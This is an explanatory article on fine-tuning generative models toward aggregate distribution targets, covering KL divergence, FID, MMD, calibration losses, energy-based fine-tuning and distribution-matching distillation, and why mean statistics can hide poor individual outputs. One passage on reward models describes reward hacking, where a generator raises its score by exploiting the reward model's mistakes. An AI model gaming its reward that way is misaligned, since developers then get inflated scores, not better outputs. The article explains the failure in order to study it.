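# Distribution-matching fine-tuning and feedback on individual outputs

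## Training signals about a whole distribution and about a single output

A generative model produces new images, texts, molecules or protein structures resembling the examples it learned from. Developers usually train a base model on a very large collection of examples, then adjust it in a shorter second round of training called fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning signals apply to the outputs as a group, such as a requirement that half of the generated faces be women or that the average score reach a certain level. Others apply to one output at a time, such as a low mark for a picture of a hand with six fingers.

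The mean score of a set of outputs can hide failures that the individual scores reveal. Suppose a model draws ten pictures, a judge scores each from 0 to 10, and the developer has set a target mean of 6. The set meets the target exactly if all ten pictures score 6, but also if six score 10 and four score 0. A developer who looks only at the mean has no reason to prefer either set and doesn't learn that the second contains four ruined pictures.

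### Properties, targets and quality

In mathematical terms the model is a probability distribution p(x) over possible outputs x, and generating means drawing from it. A model that takes instructions has a separate distribution for each prompt, p(x | prompt). A property h(x) is anything one can measure on a single output, such as its length, its class or its score. An aggregate target is a condition on the outputs taken together, most simply on the average of a property:

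E[h(x)] = h*

Here E is the average over draws from p, and h* is the desired value. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, call a model calibrated when it satisfies this equation. The equation can also describe class shares. If h(x) is 1 for a picture of a fox and 0 for anything else, E[h(x)] is the probability that the model produces a picture of a fox.

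Per-sample quality, q(x), is how good one output is by itself. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) defines a generator's quality as the average of q(x) over its outputs. Here q might be the numerical accuracy of each sample or an automatic rating such as ImageReward, which predicts how people would judge a picture. This average, the model's mean quality, is an aggregate, and it is the same for the two invented sets.

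A target for an average does constrain every output, though, when it is set at the extreme of its possible range. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) give the example of a language model that must write about sports in 100% of its texts and mention a female character in 50% of them. Each condition sets the average of a yes-or-no property. They call the first pointwise, because an average of 1.0 requires every text to be about sports, and the second distributional, because an average of 0.5 doesn't determine which texts mention a female character. A target mean of 10 in the picture case would likewise have ruled out any zeros.

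Distribution matching is training that brings a model's distribution, or chosen statistics of it, close to a target. Matching a single average is the weakest form. Matching a whole histogram is stricter because it fixes how often each value occurs. A target of "all pictures at 6" rules out the second invented set, which matched the target mean. Smith and colleagues built a histogram target for models that generate protein structures. Parts of a protein chain coil into helices or stretch into strands, and for up to 99 pairs of cutoffs they used a database to find the share of natural proteins whose helix and strand content lay at or below both. Each pair of cutoffs defines a yes-or-no property with its own target average, so the histogram is a long list of averages. *Bridging the Simulation-to-Experiment Gap with Generative Models using Adversarial Distribution Alignment* (2026) points out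 that, in theory, a rich enough list determines the full distribution of the measured properties. Its own method replaces the list with a neural network that learns which functions of the properties to compare.

The strictest target is the full distribution of outputs for each prompt. Matching only the overall distribution across prompts is weaker. If users asked for cats and dogs equally often, a model that drew dogs for every cat request and cats for every dog request would produce the right share of each animal, even though every picture would be wrong. A target applied to each prompt separately can also be weak if it constrains only an average. Smith and colleagues had a language model write children's stories about characters in various professions, coded each character as −1 for male, 0 for ambiguous and 1 for female, and set a target average of 0 for every profession. A model could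 meet that target by writing equal numbers of male and female characters, or by leaving every character's gender ambiguous.

### Three ways to compare distributions

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same output. For a model p and a target t it is

KL(p ‖ t) = E[log(p(x) / t(x))], with x drawn from p.

KL(p ‖ t) is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under p than under t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If 80% of the faces p makes are women and 50% of the faces t makes are, then KL(p ‖ t) for gender alone is about 0.19, while KL(t ‖ p) is about 0.22. This asymmetry is one reason Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, classes KL as a divergence and not a true distance. A practical weakness is that KL becomes infinite when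 the first distribution produces outputs that the second never does. In fine-tuning, KL is mostly used to keep a model near its base model. Smith and colleagues, for instance, look for the model that meets the target with the least KL divergence from the base.

Two folders of pictures come without probabilities, however, and for many image models the probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute. The usual way round this is a feature space: a pretrained network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and one compares the lists. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, used the image classifier Inception for this. They summarized each set of pictures by the mean μ of its features and by their covariance Σ, a matrix that records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The Fréchet distance between the two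 sets is then

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the centers of the two sets and the second compares their spreads. With a single feature the formula shrinks to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Treating the judge's scores as that feature, the two invented sets have the same mean and standard deviations of 0 and √24, so the distance between them is 24.

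When the features come from an Inception network, the measure is called the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Researchers compute the same formula on features from other networks for videos and protein structures, as Lee and Kim describe.

Two distributions are equal when the averages of a sufficiently rich family of functions all agree. Heusel and colleagues start from this fact but, for practical reasons, compare only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance. The resulting formula is exact for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Real features need not be bell-shaped, so Wu describes FID as a Gaussian proxy that takes less computation than a fuller comparison. *MIND* (2026), which proposes an alternative to FID, notes that very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance. For example, suppose one set of pictures has five scores of 4 and five of 8, and another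 has the scores 2, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 10. Both of these invented sets have mean 6 and variance 4, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, although only the second contains a picture as bad as a 2.

FID also has to be computed over many images, so it can't usefully score a single one. It uses 2,048 Inception features, and estimating their covariance properly takes at least about that many images. According to *MIND*, the usual sample is 10,000 or 50,000.

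Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the bell-shaped stand-in. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap between the two distributions' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. When the family comes from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two outputs are, the squared MMD is

MMD²(p, t) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

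with x and x′ drawn independently from p, and y and y′ from t. This is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across them. If the sets are alike, their members resemble each other across the sets as much as within them, and the terms cancel.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. If k multiplies the two scores, the three terms for the two original sets of ten scores are 36, −72 and 36, and the MMD is zero. This kernel compares only the means, a special case that *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) describes. If k is instead 1 when two scores are equal and 0 otherwise, the terms are 1, 0 and 0.52, and the squared MMD is 1.52. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.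 With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

An expected score is linear in the model's distribution, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stresses, but Fréchet distance and MMD are not. If the target is half cats and half dogs, a model that draws only cats and a model that draws only dogs are each far from it, yet a pool with equal numbers of pictures from both has exactly the right shares. The pool's mean score, by contrast, is the average of the two models' mean scores. This difference matters for training because a picture's contribution to a mean score is fixed, while its contribution to a Fréchet distance or an MMD depends on what else the model draws. Under either distance, one more cat helps a model that produces only dogs and hurts one that produces mostly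 cats.

### Feedback on one output

Instance-level feedback is a label, score, comparison or correction attached to a particular output. Scores are the simplest form, and they often come from software. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its text, and HPS, which estimates human preference. In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two outputs. The judge doesn't have to invent a scale, but the result doesn't show whether either output is good. Even a comparison between two of the ruined pictures in the invented case can produce a winner. A marked error shows which part of an output is wrong, such as one false sentence in an otherwise sound answer. A correction gives the most information because it also supplies what should have been there.

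Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often gather a limited number and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a single output. Errors in the judgments (label noise) carry over into its predictions. The generator can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of producing better outputs, which researchers call reward hacking.

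Scores for single outputs also have a limitation, because they don't measure variety. Ten copies of one excellent picture would each earn a 10. *Policy-based Tuning* warns that rewards for single images can fail to penalize mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of the variety it should, so it adds a reward based on FID.

### Where supervised fine-tuning belongs

Supervised fine-tuning is the most common way to adapt a language model. Developers gather prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

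−Σ log p(answer | prompt),

summed over the examples. With one term per example, this looks like instance-level feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the short derivation that shows otherwise. Write the KL divergence from the data to the model as a difference of two averages over the data:

KL(data ‖ p) = E[log data(x)] − E[log p(x)].

The first average depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the supervised loss per example. Reducing the loss therefore reduces the KL divergence, and ideally the model's distribution for each prompt ends up equal to that of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning thus aims for the strongest kind of distribution matching.

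So the model reproduces whatever mixture the data contains. A model trained perfectly on the second invented set would draw a ruined picture four times in ten. The loss has no term that separates better examples from worse ones. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) translates the loss into the terms of reinforcement learning and finds that every token, or word piece, of an example answer receives the same credit of 1. A prompt may also have many valid answers, of which a real dataset contains only a few. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Entropic Distribution Matching in Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs*, argue that fitting those few too closely reduces the variety of the model's answers.

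The model's own outputs never enter this loss. Consider a model that reproduces the data in 99% of its outputs and produces garbage in the remaining 1%. Its KL(data ‖ p) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and only because good answers are 1% less likely than in the data. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ data), averages over the model's outputs and would be infinite if the data contained nothing like the garbage. Li and colleagues build their method on the reverse form so that the model learns from its own mistakes as well as from examples. Other methods of this kind must generate new answers from the model during training, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) counts as an additional requirement.

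Whether a loss is a sum over examples is therefore a poor guide to the kind of signal it gives. Training on individual scores also aims at an average, E[q(x)], and the two invented sets have the same average. The difference is whether the signal distinguishes one output from another. A standard method that Passaro and colleagues describe subtracts the group's mean from each score and uses the remainder to make an output more or less probable. In the second set each 10 becomes +4 and each 0 becomes −6, so training makes the ruined pictures less probable. A penalty on the gap between the group's mean and the target of 6 is already zero, so it doesn't change the model. If the mean were 7, that penalty would even make the high-scoring pictures less probable, because doing so lowers the mean toward 6.

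A signal can give each output its own number without being instance-level in this sense. *Policy-based Tuning* gives each picture a reward equal to the change in FID when that picture is left out of the set, with a positive reward if the set gets worse without it. The reward measures the picture's effect on how well the set matches a reference set, so a flawed picture can receive a high reward if it has features that the rest of the set lacks.

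Judgments of single outputs can still affect supervised fine-tuning through the choice of data. A developer judges each picture when removing the four ruined ones before training, and an editor judges each of the model's answers when correcting them for use as the next training examples. Both improve the target distribution without changing the loss function.

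## How fine-tuning toward an aggregate target works

An aggregate target doesn't determine a model by itself. Suppose a base model produces numbers in two well-separated clusters, half of them above zero and half below, and its developer wants 80% above. The model could get there by producing more of every number in the upper cluster, or by repeating one of those numbers in 80% of its outputs. Smith and colleagues settle the choice by looking for the model that meets the target with the least change. With b for the base model's distribution, the problem is to

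minimize KL(p ‖ b) subject to E[h(x)] = h*.

In this example h(x) is 1 for a number above zero and 0 for any other, and h* is 0.8.

### The exponential tilt

When p can be any distribution, the solution is an exponential tilt of the base model:

t(x) = b(x) · exp(α·h(x)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α is the number that makes the average of h(x) equal h*. A positive α makes outputs with a high h(x) more probable. With several properties, each has its own h(x) and α, and the exponent is the sum of their products.

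A short argument shows that no other distribution meets the target at a lower cost. The logarithm of t(x)/b(x) is α·h(x) − log Z. Its average is therefore α·h* − log Z under every distribution that meets the target, including t itself and any competitor c. Under t, this average is KL(t ‖ b). Splitting log(c/b) into log(c/t) + log(t/b) and averaging over c then gives

KL(c ‖ b) = KL(c ‖ t) + KL(t ‖ b).

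The first term on the right is zero if c equals t and positive otherwise, so every competitor other than t is farther from the base model than t is. Khalifa and colleagues also rely on this equation, which they call the Pythagorean identity.

For a single share there is a formula for α. If the base model's share is s, then

α = ln( h*(1 − s) / ((1 − h*)s) ).

Raising the share of numbers above zero from 0.5 to 0.8 requires α = ln 4, or about 1.386. The tilt multiplies the probability of every number above zero by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The probabilities then sum to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and dividing by this total gives final multipliers of 1.6 above zero and 0.4 below. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

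Because the multiplier depends only on h(x), any two outputs with the same h(x) keep their relative odds. If one in ten of the outputs above zero was flawed before the tilt, one in ten is flawed afterward. At a target of 0% or 100%, α would have to be infinite, and the solution removes the outputs on the wrong side and rescales the rest.

### Two losses for one problem

A real generator has too many possible outputs for anyone to apply the multipliers directly, so the developer has to adjust its weights until it behaves like the tilt. Smith and colleagues offer two losses for this. The relax loss replaces the strict requirement with a penalty:

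‖E[h(x)] − h*‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ b).

The first term is the squared gap between the current average and the target. The second charges for distance from the base model, at a rate λ that the developer chooses. Among all distributions, the one with the lowest relax loss is again an exponential tilt, with

α = (2/λ)(h* − E[h(x)]).

The gap on the right side of the equation can't reach zero, because α would then be zero and the model would be back at its starting point. In the two-cluster example, solving the equation gives a final share of about 75% for λ = 0.1 and about 79% for λ = 0.01. A smaller λ brings the model closer to the target but lets it move farther from the base model.

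Training estimates the squared gap from a batch of M outputs, whose average fluctuates around the model's true average. With M = 100 and a true share that exactly matches a target of 0.8, the squared gap in the batch still averages 0.16/100 = 0.0016. Without a correction, this error would push the model to make h(x) less variable, which is not part of the target. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of the variance of h(x) divided by M, computed from the same batch.

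The reward loss works in two stages. It first estimates α from N outputs of the base model, by finding the value that maximizes

α·h* − log( (1/N) Σ exp(α·h(xₙ)) ).

At the maximum, the weighted average over these N outputs is exactly h*. Sampling error affects the estimate. If 480 of 1,000 outputs fell above zero instead of 500, the estimate would be 1.47 instead of 1.386, and a model trained to match it perfectly would put about 81% of its outputs above zero.

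The second stage trains the model to minimize its KL divergence from the estimated tilt. Apart from a constant, this equals

KL(p ‖ b) − E[α·h(x)],

which is the usual objective of reward fine-tuning, with α·h(x) as the reward. In the example every number above zero earns 1.386 and every other number earns nothing. The KL term keeps the model from moving entirely above zero, and the two forces balance at 80%.

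The relax loss also amounts to a reward on each output, but its α changes during training. The reward is (2/λ)(h* − E[h(x)])·h(x), which shrinks as the average E[h(x)] approaches the target h* and changes sign if the average overshoots. Under either loss, an output's training signal depends on its measured properties and its probability under the two models.

Both losses use the same kind of update. The model generates a batch, and training makes each output more or less probable according to how it affects the loss. This requires computing the model's output probabilities, which is not possible for some image generators. The property can be any measurement, even a label from another AI model, because training does not differentiate h(x).

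### Rare outputs and many targets

Smith and colleagues tested both losses on an artificial problem with a known answer. They used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. They built the model so that, before calibration, its final outputs followed the two-cluster distribution exactly. Any error therefore came from the calibration. With suitable settings, both losses accurately moved the share from 0.5 to 0.8.

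Smith and colleagues then made one cluster rare and set the target at half its current share. With 100 outputs per batch, both losses removed 80 to 90% of the error when the share was 1%, and about half of it at 0.1%, where only about one batch in ten contains a rare output. Results worsened at lower shares, although they suspect that larger batches would help. For shares under 10%, the relax loss also moved the model farther from the base model than the target required.

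In another test, both losses raised the rare cluster to 80% of outputs from a starting share as low as 0.1%. The resulting KL divergence from the original model was about 5 nats, compared with 0.19 in the earlier test. When the starting share was lower, the reward loss didn't change the model. With the relax loss, some runs happened to draw enough rare outputs to come close to the ideal tilt, while others didn't change the model at all. Fine-tuning of this kind reweights what the model already produces, so it can't make the wanted outputs more common if they never appear.

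The two losses differ most when there are many targets. Smith and colleagues gave the model k coordinates, each with two clusters, and set a target of 0.8 for every coordinate. The relax loss removed most of the error for up to 1,000 targets, though its excess KL grew in proportion to k. The reward loss worked well with fewer than 10 targets, but with more than 30 the estimate of α usually didn't exist, even with 100,000 base outputs. The estimate exists only if some weighting of those outputs meets every target at once, which requires at least one output with 80% or more of its coordinates above zero. About 5% of outputs meet this condition when there are 10 coordinates, but fewer than one in a billion do when there are 100.

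The relax loss outperformed the reward loss even when the researchers supplied the exact α, so error in estimating α does not explain the whole gap. They still suggest trying the reward loss first when computing time is short, because the relax loss requires a separate training run for each value of λ tried.

### Distributional control of language models

Smith and colleagues trace the tilt to work on maximum entropy from the 1950s, and researchers in molecular simulation have long used it to match simulations to laboratory averages. Khalifa and colleagues brought it to language model fine-tuning in 2020, using GPT-2 as the base model. Like the reward loss, their method estimates α by reweighting samples from the base model and then trains a model to imitate the tilt.

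Khalifa and colleagues, however, minimize KL(t ‖ p), which averages over the target, whereas the reward loss minimizes KL(p ‖ t), which averages over the model. They can't sample from the target directly, so they draw texts from a stand-in, at first the base model, and weight each text by how much more probable it is under the target than under the stand-in. Training then makes each text more probable in proportion to its weight. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the stand-in is, it replaces the stand-in. If the stand-in matched the target exactly, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples.

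Khalifa and colleagues compared this with maximizing a reward in 17 experiments where every text had to satisfy a condition, such as containing the word "Paris" or sounding very positive. Plain reward maximization reached high scores early but moved the model far from GPT-2. Any text that meets the condition earns full reward, however badly it reads, so the "very positive" texts included strings such as "quality performance performance performance". A variant that trained the model to produce the texts with the highest probability under the target generated the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, because a model can maximize that objective by repeating the single most probable text.

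A third rival method maximized the reward minus a KL penalty, and two sentences made up about 80% of its sample. The objective doesn't explain this repetition, because its ideal solution is also an exponential tilt, which preserves the relative odds of all the texts that meet the condition. The repetition must therefore have come from the training procedure, which Khalifa and colleagues also found unstable. With a KL penalty, the developer sets the strength of the tilt, and that determines the share of texts that meet the condition, whereas in distributional control the developer sets the share and the method computes the strength needed to reach it.

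In practice, the method didn't always reach the target share. Khalifa and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. With a target of 50%, the share of generated biographies that were about women rose from about 7% to about 36%. In a run with four targets at once, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and those of artists from about 10% to 32%, both short of their 40% targets. Business and sports biographies, which had targets of 10%, fell to 10.2% and 11.9%. The condition-based experiments also fell short of 100%. The tilt satisfies its targets by construction, so these shortfalls come mainly from the difficulty of training a network to reproduce it.

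### Matching the average features of text

A developer can match thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from each output, instead of choosing a few properties to match. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* and call it energy-based fine-tuning. They were motivated by a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each word from the correct preceding words. In use, the model must continue from its own words, and early mistakes can lead to situations it rarely met in training.

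Training starts with pairs of a prompt c and a reference completion y. The model writes several completions ŷ of its own, and a frozen copy of the original model turns each text into a feature vector φ, taken from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The loss compares average features, separately for each prompt:

E‖E[φ(c, ŷ)] − E[φ(c, y)]‖²,

where the outer average runs over prompts. For one prompt this is a squared MMD whose kernel multiplies feature vectors. The data usually contain one reference per prompt, so the average over references is unknown. Substituting the single reference adds only a constant to the expected loss, and the model's updates stay correct on average.

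The update gives completion j, out of n, the reward

rⱼ = 2φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(ŷₖ),

with the sum over the other completions. The first term is large for a completion that resembles the reference, and the second subtracts its resemblance to the model's other completions. Suppose the data contain continuations A and B equally often after some prompt, with feature vectors of length 1 at right angles. If the model writes A three times and B once, the average reward over the possible references is −1/3 for each A and 1 for the B. Training makes B more probable because the model has underproduced it, even if both continuations are equally good.

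Jelassi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions with answers. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests. The table gives each method's best results over a range of settings, with "supervised loss" and "feature loss" measured on examples held out from training.

| Training | Correct, most probable answer | Correct in at least one of 16 tries | Supervised loss | Feature loss |
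|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Rewards from tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched or beat the test-based rewards without using information about whether a program worked. It even reached a lower supervised loss than supervised fine-tuning. The main runs added a small amount of the supervised loss to the objective, but feature matching alone also achieved this. Test-based rewards had a clear lead in only one comparison, which followed a preliminary round of supervised training. They gave 52.9% correct on a single random try, against 51.0% for the energy-based method.

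A closer match to the data doesn't explain every gain from energy-based fine-tuning. On raw Python code, which had no tests to use as a reward, energy-based and supervised fine-tuning ended with almost the same feature loss (0.320 and 0.321) and supervised loss (0.499 and 0.501). Yet the energy-based model answered 54.8% of the test problems correctly, compared with 50.4% for the supervised model. Using a feature network with random weights made the results only modestly worse, and using a larger pretrained one didn't improve them. The results suffered more without the rescaling step that keeps a few directions from dominating the features.

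With a KL penalty added to the feature loss, the ideal solution for each prompt is, as in the calibration method, an exponential tilt of the starting model, with one coefficient per feature. Jelassi and colleagues use this result to interpret their method but leave the penalty out of their experiments.

The loss is zero whenever the average features agree, even if one completion errs in one direction and another errs equally in the opposite direction. Rich enough features would rule this out, and Jelassi and colleagues hypothesize that theirs come close. Even then, the model learns to reproduce common mistakes in the reference answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. A bug that barely changes the features would barely change the reward. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, which generated only eight tokens at a time in training, though the improvement in feature loss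 persisted in longer texts.

### Matching a slower model's pictures

Distribution matching can also take a model as its target. Diffusion models make good pictures but need tens or hundreds of steps for each. In *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a copy of such a model to produce a picture in a single step. They wanted the copy's pictures to follow the same distribution as the original's, without having to reproduce each one.

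Their objective is KL(p ‖ t), with p for the student and t for the target. Neither probability is practical to compute for a finished picture, but training needs only the direction in which to change it. That direction comes from the score function, s(x) = ∇ log p(x), which has nothing to do with a rating. It describes how to alter the pixels of x so that x becomes more probable under p. If G is the student and θ its weights, the gradient of the objective is

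E[(s_student(x) − s_target(x)) · dG/dθ].

A diffusion model contains an estimate of its score function, because the way it removes noise from a picture reveals which changes make the picture more probable. In each training step, the student turns random noise into a picture, and the procedure adds fresh noise to it. A frozen copy of the teacher and a second denoiser, trained on the student's pictures, each reconstruct the picture. The difference between the two reconstructions gives the update, which moves the student's pictures toward the teacher's reconstruction and away from the other. The second denoiser then trains on the student's latest pictures. The added noise makes the student's and teacher's distributions overlap. This is needed because the teacher's score function is unreliable for pictures unlike any it was trained on.

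Yin and colleagues also used a second loss, which compared individual pictures. They recorded the teacher's pictures for a fixed set of noise inputs and penalized the student for deviating from them on the same inputs. With both losses, the student reached an FID of 2.62 on small ImageNet pictures in one step, compared with 2.32 for the teacher in 512 steps (lower is better). Without distribution matching, the student's FID was 9.21, and its pictures lost realism and structure. Without the second loss, its FID was 5.61, and it tended toward mode collapse, repeatedly producing the same grey car.

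*Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) later removed the paired pictures. At first this made training unstable, and the average brightness of the generated pictures fluctuated, because the second denoiser didn't adapt fast enough to the changing student. Updating that denoiser five times for each student update restored the original quality on ImageNet.

The repeated grey car points to a weakness of the objective itself. KL(p ‖ t) averages over the student's pictures, so a kind of picture that the student never makes contributes nothing to the average. As *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains, no gradient then brings the missing kind back. *CoDMD* (2026) calculates that if the target consists of separate groups of pictures and the student can produce only one of them, its lowest possible divergence is −ln w, where w is that group's share of the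 target. For a target of 80% cats and 20% dogs, the lowest possible divergence is 0.22 for a student that draws only cats and 1.61 for one that draws only dogs, so the objective favors drawing only cats.

Even a student that can draw both would receive little correction. If it draws only cats, and draws them perfectly, each cat is 1.25 times as probable under the student as under the target. Score functions ignore a constant factor, as Yin and colleagues note, so the student and target have the same score at every cat, and the update is zero even though the divergence is 0.22. For the same reason, an update based on score functions barely corrects a model that splits two well-separated clusters 50–50 instead of 80–20, which is the error that the calibration method corrects. The difference shows up in the scores only when the noise is heavy enough to blur the clusters together.

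The usual symptom is therefore good pictures with too little variety. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports this pattern for the plain method and explains that the student can lower its loss by mapping different noise inputs to a narrower set of highly probable pictures. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which extends the approach to text, lists several versions that instead minimize the squared difference between the score functions. When the noise is light, that difference is also close to zero for well-separated groups, even if their proportions are wrong.

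Distribution matching may also contribute less to the quality of the pictures than its name suggests. Text-to-image models usually rely on guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what a model predicts with the prompt and without it. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) separates the update used in practice into two parts. One is the difference between the target's and the student's score functions. The other applies the teacher's guidance to the student's picture, without any comparison with the student's distribution. *Decoupled DMD* tests each part alone and both together, and concludes that guidance is mainly responsible for turning a slow model into a fast one, while distribution matching keeps training stable. Yin and colleagues used guidance in their text-to-image experiments, so the quality of those pictures doesn't clearly show what distribution matching achieves by itself.

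## Why mediocre outputs can satisfy an aggregate target

A fine-tuned model can meet its aggregate target exactly and still produce poor outputs, even if nothing went wrong in training. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### Different distributions with the same statistics

A fair coin that pays +1 for heads and −1 for tails has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), so the Fréchet distance computed from their means and variances is zero. But the coin produces only +1 and −1, and the normal distribution produces exactly those values with probability zero. If good outputs are the numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, about 38% of draws from the normal distribution are good, and none of the coin's are.

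The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative to FID, also can't distinguish the coin from the bell curve. KID is a squared MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree three, so it is zero whenever all moments up to the third agree (Chen, 2026, *What FID Hides*). The coin and the bell curve both have a third moment of 0 and first differ in the fourth, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the bell curve.

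Chen shows that for any distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. The second distribution can be Gaussian, unless the first one already is, in which case it can be a non-Gaussian distribution with the same moments. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a standard normal and a uniform distribution over a cube whose sides run from −√3 to √3, which match in any number of dimensions. It adds that using a different feature network doesn't help, because the weakness comes from reducing the features to their mean and covariance.

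Very few distinct outputs are needed to match a mean and covariance. According to *MIND*, if the features vary along r independent directions, 2r points can reproduce both statistics. The points lie in pairs on either side of the mean, one pair per direction, and each point's distance from the mean is the square root of the total variance. Each pair's probability is its direction's share of that variance. With one feature, this gives the coin. With Inception's 2,048 features, it takes at most 4,096 points. *MIND* then started from 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted each copy's pixels to bring its features close to one of the points. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, although the changes were too small to see.

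Chen started with 512 small images of noise and adjusted their pixels to match the feature mean and covariance of ImageNet photographs, which lowered their FID to 24.7. A set of 512 real photographs that Chen had kept out of the matching scored 58.6, because so few images give a poor estimate of the covariance. The adjusted images still looked like noise. Larger samples don't stop FID from missing differences like this. Chen also built a set of feature vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real ones but formed two clusters. With 25,000 samples, FID was 2.00 between this set and real features, and 1.99 between two sets of real features.

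These experiments adjusted pixels or features directly against the statistics, and Chen scored the noise images against the same photographs used to adjust them. The results show that this failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained generators.

Matching more statistics narrows the gap, and an MMD with a Gaussian kernel could in principle close it, but only in the feature space. Feature networks are trained to recognize what a picture shows. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that this training discards information about texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people are sensitive to. If a clean picture and a garbled one have the same features, replacing one with the other doesn't change any distance computed from those features.

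### Reweighting leaves each class as it was

Even if a developer cares about only one statistic, such as the share of foxes among animal pictures, and measures it perfectly, the exponential tilt changes only how often foxes appear. It doesn't improve the fox pictures, because outputs with the same h(x) keep their relative odds. The new overall share of good outputs is the average of each class's old share, weighted by the new class frequencies.

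Suppose a model draws 90% lions and 10% foxes, and that 80% of the lions are good but only 40% of the foxes are. Tilting the model to equal shares multiplies the probability of every lion by 5/9 and of every fox by 5.

| Share of all pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good lions | 72% | 40% |
| Flawed lions | 18% | 10% |
| Good foxes | 4% | 20% |
| Flawed foxes | 6% | 30% |
| All good pictures | 76% | 60% |

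The classes are now perfectly balanced, and the share of good pictures has dropped from 76% to 60%. That share would have risen if the model drew foxes better than lions. But if the training data contained few examples of a class, the model may draw it both rarely and badly.

A tilt changes mean quality only to the extent that h(x) predicts quality, so mean quality stays the same if the two are unrelated. Mean quality rises if h(x) measures quality well and the target is higher than the current average of h(x).

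Steering a model during generation, without retraining it, has the same limit. To get equal numbers of men and women among generated faces, *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) nudges each step in the direction that increases

log( p(man | x) / (2p(man)) + p(woman | x) / (2p(woman)) ).

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the model's distribution by the quantity inside the logarithm gives ½·p(x | man) + ½·p(x | woman), an equal mixture of the men and women that the model already drew. For lions and foxes, the quantity is 5/9 for an output that is certainly a lion and 5 for one that is certainly a fox, the same factors as in the tilt.

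A trained network only approximates this ideal, and the approximation can introduce other flaws. For instance, after Smith and colleagues balanced the mix of animals that an image model generated, some images blended several species.

### Correct answers attached to the wrong prompts

A group statistic can stay the same when outputs are matched to the wrong prompts, as with the swapped cats and dogs. Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 questions that all have different answers. Moving every answer one question down the list, and the last one to the top, makes all 1,000 wrong without changing the set's FID, its MMD or even its overall distribution. A random shuffle would leave only one correct answer on average, however many questions there are.

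DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, tested this with images of simple shapes. They made two identical sets of 10,000 images, each paired with a condition such as a box marking where the shape should be. For 30% of the images in one set, they swapped conditions between pairs that differed in only one attribute, such as horizontal position. These shapes no longer matched their boxes, but FID stayed constant as the mismatches grew.

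Their remedy is to append the condition's features to the image's and compute the Fréchet distance on the combined list. The covariance then reflects which images go with which conditions, but only to the extent that the condition contains the relevant information. When the condition was just the type of shape, the joint distance also stayed constant, because the type is unrelated to position.

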